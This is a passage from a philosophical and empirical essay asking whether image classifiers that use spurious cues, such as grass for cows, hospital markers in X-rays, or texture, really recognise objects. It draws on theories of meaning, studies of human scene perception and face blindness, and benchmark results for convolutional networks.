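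Under the grass rule, cows lead to the answer "cow" only because they stand on grass. If grass lost its effect, cows would have none, but grass would still produce the answer if there were no cows. By Fodor's test, the state therefore means *grass* rather than *cow*. The mixed rule is harder because outline and grass can each produce the answer in some pictures without the other. Neither effect depends wholly on the other, so the test does not yield a single meaning.

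Fodor meant the dependence to hold at the time, whatever the history of learning. So even if grass has its effect only because the training pictures showed cows on it, that doesn't make grass depend on cows in his sense. Making the history count would require a different kind of theory.

### What training was for

*Teleological* theories explain meaning by function. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping blood. A failing heart still has that function, so functions allow for error. On these theories, a state whose function is to indicate cows misrepresents when it occurs without a cow. Several versions allow functions to come from learning as well as evolution, so they extend naturally to trained networks. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the insides of networks, applies the idea to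 a network's internal signal for horses. If training has optimised the signal to occur exactly when horses are present, it represents horses even if a cow at night sometimes sets it off. To learn what the signal means, researchers would have to find out what training selected it for as well as what it responds to now.

Training may have selected a model's internal state for more than one thing. The standard example is a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving object. In its natural surroundings these objects are often flies, which feed it. The state that triggers its tongue could therefore be about small dark things, flies or food. On Ruth Millikan's theory, what the state means depends on what the user of the signal needs. The frog's mechanism for catching prey can do its job in the normal way only if food is there, so the state means *food*. On Karen Neander's theory, the meaning depends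 on what the visual system responds to. That system has never responded to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so, and the state means *small, dark and moving*.

A similar choice arises for the grass rule. Suppose a program learned it from photographs in which every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand. "It was detecting cows" and "it was detecting grass" would explain its success equally well. On Neander's theory, the program's state would mean *grass*, because the program never responded to cows as such. On Millikan's, it could mean *cow*, if we count a farmer who needs to know where the cows are as its user. But Millikan requires that selection or learning has fitted the maker and the user of a signal to each other, and a farmer who buys the finished program had no part in its training. The only user during training was the procedure that compared answers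 with labels, and it needed the answers to match the labels. The state could therefore also mean *picture that someone labelled "cow"*.

If the training pictures had the same make-up as the imaginary benchmark, there would be slightly more reason to choose *cow*. The training procedure would have counted "cow" as an error for every camel on grass, which suggests that the standard was never grass. However, this tells us what the program's answers were supposed to match, which may differ from what the state behind them represents. We could say that the output means *cow* because people use the word that way, even though the program detects only grass.

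Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu. A mutation makes them enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the state red causes in them means *no snorf here*. But the kimu would run towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and they may not be able to recognise a snorf. It seems much more natural to say that they see red. By the same reasoning, a program that would label any lawn "cow" detects grass, regardless of why detecting grass was useful.

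In one respect, we have less reason to say that the grass rule represents cows than that the frog represents flies. The small dark thing and the fly are the same object, so the frog's tongue hits the fly whichever description we choose, whereas grass and cows are different objects.

Relying on history also has strange consequences. Suppose one company trains a program to tell cows from camels, another trains one to tell lawns from beaches, and both end up with exactly the same grass detector. On a theory like Millikan's, the first program might be wrong about an empty meadow while the second, given the same picture and doing the same calculation, is right. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect copy of Davidson that forms by accident in a swamp, is a more extreme case. Since Swampman has no history, his brain states would have no functions and so, on the standard theories, no meaning, which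 many people find very hard to believe. Some defenders reply that this intuition is wrong, much as people in 1700 might wrongly have thought that there could be water without H₂O.

Burge has a different objection, that being accurate is not the same as being useful. An animal's predator alarm might go off far too often and still help the animal survive, for instance because running from false alarms makes it stronger.

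Even if training makes the grass rule's state mean *cow*, that would not show that the rule recognises cows. It would only mean that the rule's answer for a camel on grass is a false claim about cows instead of a true claim about grass. So anyone who thinks recognition requires representation needs both a state that is about cows and a process that produces that state because a cow is there. The second requirement is close to what people want when they object that a model uses the wrong cue.

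### Leaving the meaning open

We could also accept that there is no single right answer. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) argues that the frog's state is indeterminate between the candidates, roughly as "bald" is vague. His main evidence is that experts can't agree even on which answer a good theory should give. This would be surprising if the frog's state had one definite meaning, since they know all the facts about frogs.

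Bergman places the candidate contents on a scale from "low", close to what triggers the state, to "high", close to what makes it useful. The choice involves a trade-off between accuracy and usefulness. On the imaginary benchmark, the grass rule answers "cow" 500 times. All 500 answers are correct if "cow" means *grass*, but only 475 are if it means *cow*. Each correct answer is then more useful to someone looking for cows.

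In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga thinks that accepting indeterminacy about what a state represents has consequences that are too hard to accept. We may disagree about whether a dragonfly's neurons represent prey or a black dot, but we are reluctant to say that there is no answer. If we did say so, we might have to say the same about many unconscious states in the human brain, which cognitive scientists usually describe as having definite contents. Artiga also rejects the idea that such a state represents all the candidates at once, since no scientist would say that a dragonfly represents a black, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito.

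Bergman answers that the indeterminacy need not spread to human beliefs, because we draw inferences from them. A person who believes that there is a cow in the field also expects it to moo, to have a far side and perhaps to move. A reader commenting on the dialogue about horse signals similarly suggests that such a signal is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch will reveal. The grass rule, the shape rule and the mixed rule make no predictions from their "cow" states. They only print a label, which makes indeterminacy quite plausible for all three. If the grass rule's state is indeterminate, there may be no fact about whether the rule was wrong about the meadow, though there is still a fact about whether it responded to a cow.

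### Tests for having a concept

The connection between inference and meaning suggests a more demanding standard, that recognising a cow *as a cow* requires the concept of a cow. Theories of concepts differ so much that it would be easy to pick a definition that rules out machines from the start. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, tries to avoid this with modest tests that some animals can pass.

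Two of them come from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. The first is *recombination*. Suppose a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog seems to have separate representations of individuals and roles that it can combine in different ways. The other is *independence from the stimulus*, the ability to represent things that are not in front of the animal. Many animals can do this, for instance when they travel to a distant place by a route they have never used.

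Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels add a *minimal semantic net*, based on experiments with a parrot called Alex, who could say whether two objects were the same or different, and in what respect, even when he had never seen them before. On their account, having the concept of a colour requires at least one contrasting colour and at least two contrasting properties of another sort, such as two shapes, that can combine with either colour. Sorting things by how they look, such as birds by their beaks, is not enough.

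All three imaginary classifiers fail these tests. They have a contrast between cow and camel, but no second pair of properties, such as brown and white, to combine with it. They also can't produce any answer about cows without a picture. Adding more animals would not help, because it would only add contrasts of the same kind. Parrots and dogs pass the tests, and Boge thinks there is some case for insects, but the shape rule fails them just as clearly as the grass rule does, so they are a poor way to find out whether a classifier has used the wrong cue. They are much better at separating a simple classifier from a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text together and answers in text, because people can ask such a model about a brown cow on a beach without showing it one.

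### Proxies for concepts

Boge concludes that deep neural networks do not have concepts but do develop *functional concept proxies*. A proxy is something in the system that does everything a concept would do in a certain set of tasks, but fails to do so in some task outside that set. The definition is deliberately permissive. When a referee asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for *person*, Boge answered that it presumably does, because its designers put it there. He considers deep networks special because they can develop proxies on their own.

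Boge argues that what a network learns should not be called concepts, mainly because it has the wrong connections. Someone who learns about epigenetics keeps linking the idea to others that already mean something to them, whereas a network that generated pictures of bedrooms had linked beds to meaningless greyish-violet smudges. He also points to adversarial examples, which he compares to a police officer failing to recognise a fugitive who has put on a tiny bit of make-up. We wouldn't conclude that the officer had an alien concept of that person. This comparison is less convincing if Ilyas and colleagues are right that the fragile patterns altered in adversarial examples carry real information about the object, since the make-up does not change anything that reliably identifies the fugitive.

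Boge was writing about the networks of around 2022, and he expected that systems with several kinds of input would soon be better candidates for having concepts.

The grass rule has a proxy for *cow* in any collection where every cow stands on grass and nothing else does. The shape rule's proxy works in a much larger set of tasks. The idea of a proxy therefore replaces the yes-or-no question about recognition with the more useful question of in which tasks the state stands in for the concept. Having a proxy in this limited sense resembles the narrow, local ability that Harding and Sharadin would allow the grass rule.

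A network trained on a vast collection of data might also succeed by using a proxy that no person has a concept for, a pattern that holds very widely. Scientists would then not understand why its predictions were correct. Boge calls this the *Actually Smart Hans problem*. Boge quotes a staff member at Foldit, an online game about protein structure, who wrote in 2020 that the program AlphaFold had made it easier to predict the shapes of proteins but had not directly improved our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its shape.

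His evidence that networks find such patterns comes from particle physics. Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a new particle. They gave it basic measurements, but not the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from them. They then reweighted the data so that the mass carried no information. In one version of the simulation, the network could then do no better than guess. In another, this happened only after they also removed information about the different angles at which two kinds of particle flew off. The network had evidently been relying on the same quantities that physicists use, without being given them.

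Chang and colleagues could run this test only because physicists already had the concept of mass and knew what to remove. If a network used a quantity that nobody had thought of, there would be no obvious experiment to run. Boge thinks the problem is worse as long as networks have only proxies, because a system with real concepts could explain what it had found.

This makes it difficult to tell a model that recognises objects from a "Clever Hans" that relies on spurious cues. Suppose a model picks out sick cows from photographs more reliably than any vet, and nobody can say how. It may have found an early sign of disease unknown to vets, or it may be responding to the lighting in the barn where the farmer keeps the sick animals. Its score on photographs from that farm would be the same in both cases, and the vets could not rule out a real sign of disease just because they don't know of one.

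## What makes a correlation spurious, and whether humans rely on such cues too

If the model that picks out sick cows is responding to the lighting in the barn, most people would call its cue spurious. They probably wouldn't if it had found a sign of disease unknown to vets. Vets use neither cue, so "spurious" should mean more than "not what people use". Otherwise the only objection to the grass rule is that it differs from how people recognise objects, but people use backgrounds too.

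Researchers often leave the meaning of "spurious" open. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation, with some papers giving more than one. In 44% the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 36% that the cue is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that relying on it does harm, and in 18% that a human wouldn't use it. Only 4% used a causal definition, although statisticians usually define a spurious correlation as one that isn't causal.

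These objections often apply to the same case, which makes them easy to confuse. Bell and Wang include the example of a network that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, its position varies between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose by it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. With cows and grass, some of the objections apply and others don't.

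### Links that change from place to place

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious if we can't count on it to continue unchanged. To make this testable, they divide the data into *environments*, such as photographs from different countries. A cue *C* is *invariant* if it is equally good evidence for the label *Y* in all of them:

P(*Y* = cow | *C* = *c*) in environment *e* = P(*Y* = cow | *C* = *c*) in environment *e*′

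This must hold for every pair of environments and every value *c* that the cue takes in both. The three test sets of cows and camels can serve as environments. In the set with the usual backgrounds, 475 of the 500 grassy pictures show cows, so the probability of a cow given grass is 0.95. In the shuffled set, 250 of the 500 grassy pictures show cows, so the probability is 0.50.

| | Usual backgrounds | Shuffled | All swapped |
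|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cow, given grass | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probability of a cow, given a cow-like outline | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The outline meets the condition and grass does not, but an engineer can discover this only by keeping the environments separate. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Suppose each country supplies as many camel pictures as cow pictures, and pasture appears in 20% of the camel pictures from the first and 10% of those from the second. The probability of a cow given grass is then 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, which shows that the link between grass and cows is unstable. If the engineer pools equal numbers of pictures from both countries and splits them at random, as is usual, the probability is about 0.85 in every part and the link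 looks stable.

The answer also depends on which environments someone thought to include. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) contrasts Ireland, where most cow pictures have grassy backgrounds, with India, where many more show cows on city streets. A collector who never left Ireland might see no variation. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) considers the opposite extreme, in which every picture is its own environment. Grass then fails to predict the label in every environment, because a fifth of the cow pictures lack it. But the cow's own features might fail too if a few pictures labelled "cow" had no cow in them. Bell and Wang add that no useful correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so requiring one to do so would make all correlations spurious. Someone has to choose which settings matter, because past pictures don't determine this, just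 as past emeralds don't determine which prediction to make in Goodman's example.

Even a good cue can fail the condition. Suppose a set of 1,000 pictures contains 100 cows and 900 camels. The shape rule, which still mislabels 5% of each animal, labels 95 cows and 45 camels "cow". The probability that a picture with a cow-like outline shows a cow falls to 95 out of 140, or 0.68, only because cows make up a smaller share of the pictures.

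In a similar worked example from Arjovsky and colleagues, one quantity, *X*₁, helps to cause *Y*, which in turn helps to cause *X*₂. The best simple prediction of *Y* from *X*₁ multiplies *X*₁ by 1 in both training environments. The best prediction from *X*₂ multiplies it by 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other. Because this multiplier changes, they class the link between *X*₂ and *Y* as spurious, even though *X*₂ is an effect of *Y*. Similarly, flu causes fever, but a fever is better evidence of flu in January than in July.

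A simple fix for cows is to measure how often cows have the cue instead of how often the cue comes with a cow. A cow-like outline then scores 95% in every set, including the one with few cows, while grass falls from 95% to 50% to 0%.

### Causes, harms and human habits

On a causal definition, a cue is spurious if it neither makes the animal a cow nor results from its being one. Bell and Wang use the moon to show how this differs from being unstable. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so someone could predict the tides fairly well from how bright the nights are. Lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense even though it is very stable.

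Grass is an awkward case for the causal definition. It doesn't make an animal a cow, but the background in an ordinary photograph is partly an effect of the animal's kind, as fever is an effect of flu. Cows eat grass, so farmers keep them in pastures. The connection breaks completely only when someone pastes the animals onto new backgrounds.

People who call the grass spurious may mean that it isn't part of the cow, which is a version of the objection from relevance. But researchers differ on which features are essential. Some of those whom Bell and Wang quote count texture as inessential, along with the background, although a cow's hide is as much a part of it as its outline. What counts as background also depends on the available labels. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a category for the tench, a freshwater fish, and Bell and Wang reproduce a picture from it of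 an angler holding up the catch. The angler counts as background in the test because the list of labels includes "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person".

Classing cues as spurious when relying on them does harm gives yet another result. Minority groups receive a great deal of abuse online, so a mention of one is a stable predictor of abuse, but a filter that relied on it would also remove harmless posts by people who mention that they are gay. The harm done by the grass rule depends on the job. It would do little damage sorting holiday photographs, but in a car's warning system it would miss a cow standing on the road. That is an excellent reason not to install it in a car. However, the program is the same in both jobs, so the harm it does is little evidence of whether it recognises cows.

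The remaining standard is the human one, which can rule out a good cue. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people to sort artificial figures made of coloured patches into five categories. Each category had its own overall shape and a second identifying feature, such as a patch of a certain colour in a certain place. In some versions the second feature was the better guide, because only 80% of the training pictures had a shape that identified their category. People still went by shape and overlooked the clearly visible patch. Even when shape didn't identify the category and the experimenters told them what kind of feature to look for, they failed to learn the categories from such details. Convolutional networks readily learned to use these details, and relied on them more when the details were more predictive.

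By the human standard, then, the patch is spurious, although it never misleads anyone in that small world. This seems to reflect people's limits rather than anything about the patch. Training also changes which cues people use. *Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals after Training with Low Information Stimuli* describes how people learned to use arbitrary signals, such as an object's location, to settle which way an ambiguous object seemed to be turning. But *Absence of Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals* reports that sounds and spots did not influence the perceived direction even after training.

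The human standard is therefore a poor basis for the case against the grass rule. It may not even exclude grass.

### What backgrounds do to people

Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, describes experiments with Mary Potter in which people saw a photograph for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled picture, and then typed the name of the object in the foreground. Half of the objects were in their usual setting, such as a sofa in a living room or a zebra on the African plains. The others were swapped, so the zebra appeared in the living room. People named 82% of the objects correctly in their usual settings and 68% in the swapped ones.

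Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, repeated the experiment in Italian and found a larger difference, 77.4% against 56.0%. They suspected that some objects had matched the colours of their usual surroundings, so they made new pictures in grey and paired objects of similar shape, such as a street light and a living-room lamp. The difference shrank but remained, at 63.0% against 49.7%. In an earlier study that Davenport cites, people were also quicker to name an object when the background suited it.

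People can often recognise objects without a background. A different group in Davenport's experiments saw the objects on plain white and named 91% of them, nine points more than with fitting backgrounds and 23 more than with unfitting ones. Davenport suggests that an object on its own has a clearer contour, so this doesn't show that fitting backgrounds are useless. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, used a better control, which overlaid the fitting and unfitting scenes. People reported details such as how far open a laptop was. They were less precise with unfitting scenes than with the control, but no more precise with fitting ones, and the type of scene explained only about 0.2% of the variation in their errors.

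Some psychologists doubt that backgrounds affect what people see. Hollingworth and Henderson pointed out that people asked whether a picture contained a sofa say yes more often for a living room than for a street, even when there was no sofa. When they had people choose between two answers that suited the scene equally well, a fitting scene no longer helped. Davenport replies that in those tests, any object that didn't fit the scene was always the one people had to identify, which may have helped them. In Davenport's own experiment, people named objects without being offered any answers. They rarely guessed from the background, naming the object that would have suited it in only one of 168 trials with an unfitting background.

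The background seems to matter most when the object is hard to make out. *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* reports that the background significantly affected accuracy for objects seen from unusual angles but not for those seen from typical ones.

People can also identify objects from the background alone, though not often. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, asked volunteers to sort pictures into 127 categories. They got 81.25% right when only the object was visible and 18.36% when it was blacked out. The second score is far better than guessing (under 1%) but less than half the accuracy of an early network trained on backgrounds. It may still overstate how much the background helped, because the black rectangle showed the object's size and proportions.

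### Recognising someone by a coat

Some people rely on substitute cues every day. *Developmental prosopagnosia*, or face blindness, is a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces despite otherwise normal vision and memory. In *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, Lowes, McGregor and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 adults with the condition. These adults identify people by their hair, voice, walk, clothes, dogs, or usual seat. One participant knew another mother at school by her red puffer jacket. When the woman stopped wearing it in spring, the participant could no longer pick her out. It turned out that two mothers had owned the same jacket, and the participant had been calling one of them by the other's name.

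We can say, as the participant did, that the participant recognised the woman by her coat, but it seems at least as accurate to say that the participant recognised the coat and inferred who was wearing it. By contrast, someone who knows a friend's voice on the telephone recognises the friend, even without seeing their face, because a voice belongs to a person and is hard to separate from them.

The closest human counterpart to the grass rule is identifying colleagues by their desks, since a desk, like a field, is only a usual location. People with face blindness tend not to claim that such methods let them recognise people reliably. When Lowes and colleagues asked them how many people they could reliably recognise out of context, the most common answer was none, and 35% said they could not reliably recognise even their immediate family, though they presumably know who is sitting opposite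 them at breakfast.

Portch, Wignall and Bate (2023), in *Why can people with developmental prosopagnosia recognise some familiar faces?*, tried to measure how far correct answers overstate the underlying ability. They showed 23 people with developmental prosopagnosia pictures of celebrities, hair included. Participants identified 41.65% of the faces on average, compared with 89.38% for a control group. The average fell to 13.04% when the researchers counted only the faces that participants said they had recognised spontaneously, without having to work out who it was. That measure is probably too strict, because the most common reason people gave for a correct answer was that they had seen the face often enough to memorise it, which is hardly a spurious cue. Still, the 41.65% clearly includes some successes that came from a distinctive feature or a familiar photograph.

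Unusual cues are not always worse. Three participants in the survey by Lowes and colleagues could easily tell identical twins apart when their friends could not, and one attributed this to the twins' mannerisms. A cue is therefore not spurious just because most people don't use it. Otherwise, we would have to say that these participants succeeded by using a spurious cue while their friends used the proper one and failed.

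People with face blindness also differ from the grass rule in how they use cues. They combine several, try another when one fails, and often wait for the other person to speak. One participant in the study by Portch and colleagues called identifying someone "a case of informed guessing". A person who guesses that the woman in the red coat is a certain mother can discover if the guess is wrong, because they have a conception of that mother apart from the coat. The grass rule provides no such check because it uses only the grass.

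### Does the human case excuse the machine?

Someone might defend context-reliant classifiers like this:

1. People rely on the background when they name objects.
2. People nevertheless recognise objects.
3. So a machine that relies on the background recognises objects as well as we do.

The premises support the weaker conclusion that relying on the background does not rule out recognition, but not that it is enough for recognition. Whether the comparison with humans supports the claim that a particular machine recognises objects depends on what the machine can still do when the background is missing or misleading.

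| | Fitting background | Misleading background | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass rule | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Mixed rule | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| Shape rule | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| People, Davenport | 82% | 68% | 14 |
| People, Munneke and colleagues, colour | 77.4% | 56.0% | 21.4 |
| People, Munneke and colleagues, grey | 63.0% | 49.7% | 13.3 |

The argument fails for the grass rule. People can still name an object when the background is removed, and they usually can when the background is misleading. The grass rule can't classify an object in an image that has neither grass nor sand.

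It has more force for the mixed rule, which also uses both sources of information and does worse when they conflict. But the figures are not directly comparable. The people had 80 milliseconds and could type any word, so a blind guess was almost certain to be wrong. The mixed rule has only two labels to choose from, so a blind guess would be right half the time, and it can process the whole picture without a time limit. Its 60% is therefore a weaker result than the 56.0% in the Italian experiment. However, letting people type any word may have hidden some of the background's influence on them. Someone who glimpsed a camel on grass and had to answer "cow" or "camel" might well say "cow" more often than Davenport's single wrong guess in 168 trials suggests.

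Removing the background from an image can help one model recognise objects and hinder another. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), it raised one model's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% and lowered another's from 91% to 76%.

The experiments of Malhotra and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. They tested people and networks with both cues in agreement, with the cues in conflict, and with each cue alone. A similar experiment with cows and camels could give people and the model the same two labels and show them both clear and degraded pictures. The background alone would reveal little, because anyone who had to choose would say "cow" for an empty meadow. Clear pictures of the animal by itself and of the animal in the wrong setting would matter most. If the model did about as well as people on both, and the background misled it mainly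 when the picture was poor, its use of context would be no more reason than ours to deny that it recognises objects. If its accuracy fell towards 50% on an animal in plain view against grey, the comparison with people could not be used to defend the claim that it does.

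## Which cues image models have been found to use

Nearly all the object classifiers in the best-known experiments lose some accuracy when the background changes, unlike the shape rule, but they usually keep most of it. None of them behaves like the grass rule. The classifiers differ in how much accuracy they lose and in which parts of the object they use when the background is uninformative.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

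In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial labelling service a photograph of a cow on an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a photograph of cattle by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal".

A few pictures prove little, so "Recognition in Terra Incognita" reports a larger experiment with camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a picture whenever something warm or moving goes past. The experiment used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, with 15 kinds of animal. The researchers trained a convolutional network on pictures from ten of the places, then tested it on pictures taken in the same places on other days and in nine new places.

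The network mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at familiar places and 41.04% at new ones. When the experimenters cropped each picture to a box around the animal and trained a network on the crops, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping therefore cut the gap between familiar and new places from 22 percentage points to about 11, which suggests that the surroundings caused much of it. The remaining gap may come partly from the surroundings too, because a box around a coyote still contains some desert, and partly from the different camera, angle and light at a new place.

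Unlike with cows and camels, the background here can't indicate the animal directly, because a fixed camera films the same bushes whichever animal walks past. But each place has its own mix of species, so a network that could identify the place could guess which animals were likely. That would help at familiar locations but not at new ones. The network still labelled 59% of the animals correctly at new locations, so it must have been using something about the animals as well.

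*WildIng* (2026) proposes a model meant to handle a change of region, and tests it on Beery's pictures and on others from the Serengeti.

### Cutting objects out of their backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues came closer to the shuffled test of cows and camels. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds, insects, fish and vehicles, and used software to separate the objects from their backgrounds. This let them show a network a background with no object, or an object pasted onto a background from another picture.

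Pasting an object onto a new background damages the picture a little, whatever the background. To allow for this, the study compared objects on a random background with objects on a background from another picture in the same group, such as a fish pasted onto the water from a different fish picture. The table gives the results for two copies of ResNet-50, a popular convolutional network, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures of the nine groups.

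| | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a fitting background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Points lost to the random background | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Guessing would score about 11%. The two copies were almost equally accurate on the original pictures, so an ordinary test would give no reason to prefer either, but the second copy depended on the background more than twice as much. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ImageNet's larger number of pictures or its finer categories could explain the difference, and their preliminary tests supported neither explanation.

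Accuracy fell by 6 to 22 percentage points across the ten networks tested. With nine groups, a random background is wrong eight times in nine. On pictures with random backgrounds, the grass rule would lose 89 points and the mixed rule about 36, compared with pictures whose backgrounds all fit. By this measure, the real networks of 2020 fell between the mixed rule and the shape rule. The more accurate networks also tended to be misled less often by backgrounds.

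Networks do much worse on some backgrounds than their average accuracy suggests. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network assign the object to the background's group. This test is much harsher than using a random background, because an object counts as a failure if any background in a large collection fools the network. One picture of an insect's surroundings made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

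They also estimated that the networks needed the background for about 35% of the pictures, labelling the original correctly but failing once its object was on a random background. That estimate is probably too high, because some of those failures will have come from the cutting and pasting. The table shows that this lowered the ImageNet copy's accuracy by nearly 14 points even when the new background suited the object.

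Training can reduce a network's dependence on backgrounds. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored 22.3 points higher than an ordinary one when every object was placed on a background from the wrong group. When shown only backgrounds, it did barely better than guessing. It was also less accurate on ordinary photographs, so an engineer who uses this method makes the same trade-off as someone who accepts a lower benchmark score by picking the shape rule over the mixed rule.

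### The hospital in the X-ray

In medical images, the cue can be the hospital where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% at the other two, so knowing where an X-ray came from helped a lot in predicting whether the patient had pneumonia.

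Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. The metal tokens in Bell and Wang's example are one possible clue to the hospital.

The researchers measured how well the institution alone could predict pneumonia, using the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. On the combined X-rays from those two institutions, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every other patient, without using any information about the lungs, would score 0.861. A network trained to detect pneumonia on the same combination scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

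This shows that the network could have used the hospital as a cue, but Indiana's X-rays might simply have been harder to classify because of its patients or machines. Zech and colleagues got much stronger evidence by changing only the suspected cue, as Pfungst did when he moved his head deliberately. They first selected training X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, and the resulting network did about as well in Indiana as at those institutions. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score rose at the two institutions but not in Indiana.

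The network did more than identify hospitals, however. All of Indiana's X-rays come from one place, so identifying the hospital can't help rank them, yet the network scored 0.815 on them, far better than guessing. Like the mixed rule, it was apparently using both the condition it was supposed to detect and something else that usually went with it.

Other researchers repeated the mistake with COVID-19. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers of chest X-rays were accurate on images from the sources used in training and poor on images from other sources. They suggest that the networks had learned differences in X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned. They count any feature that a person would clearly rule out as a confounder. This is the human standard for spuriousness, and it works well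 enough when the feature is the make of an X-ray machine.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Texture is harder to call a spurious cue than background, because an animal's coat is part of the animal. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave objects the wrong texture using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. One of these pictures was the cat with an elephant's skin that Firestone mentions. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 about 22%.

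For several years, many researchers took this to show that convolutional networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. But the same paper gave a reason for caution. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its answers matched the shape about 81% of the time. Firestone cites this retraining.

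Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the experiment's design. The repainting covered the whole picture, including the background, so the texture's category took up much more space than the shape's. It also carried over colours and bits of outline along with the texture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

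They also think that a forced choice between two cues measures the wrong thing. A network might follow a striking texture when it conflicts with the shape but hardly need texture in ordinary pictures. So instead of setting cues against each other, they weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy survived:

- For overall shape, they cut the picture into a grid of three by three patches and shuffled them.
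- For local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a grid of six by six.
- For texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that mostly keeps edges.
- For colour, they turned the picture grey.

Twenty people and twelve networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives each one's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original photographs.

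| | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape. The 28% is strong evidence that the networks did not use texture alone, since the texture of an elephant's skin survives when the patches are shuffled. It is weaker evidence that texture matters less than shape, because the treatments were not equally severe. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 patches left less than a fifth of the shape. If they had removed texture as thoroughly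 as shape, the 80% might have been much lower. A further experiment, in which they suppressed two cues at once, partly reduces this problem. Networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

The column for overall shape is a problem for the imaginary shape rule, which identifies an animal by its outline. Cutting a picture of a cow into nine pieces and shuffling them ruins the outline, yet the people kept 97% of their accuracy. Perhaps one piece showing the cow's face is enough. If so, neither people nor networks work much like the shape rule in these photographs, and identifying an animal from its parts should count as recognition.

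Modern training made a large difference to ResNet-50 without any change in its design. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of labels, matched people most closely. The cues also depended on the subject matter, and a preference for shape would be a fault in a network for medical or aerial images. Networks trained on medical images tended to need colour, and those trained on aerial photographs needed texture, which seems reasonable when the categories include fields and housing estates.

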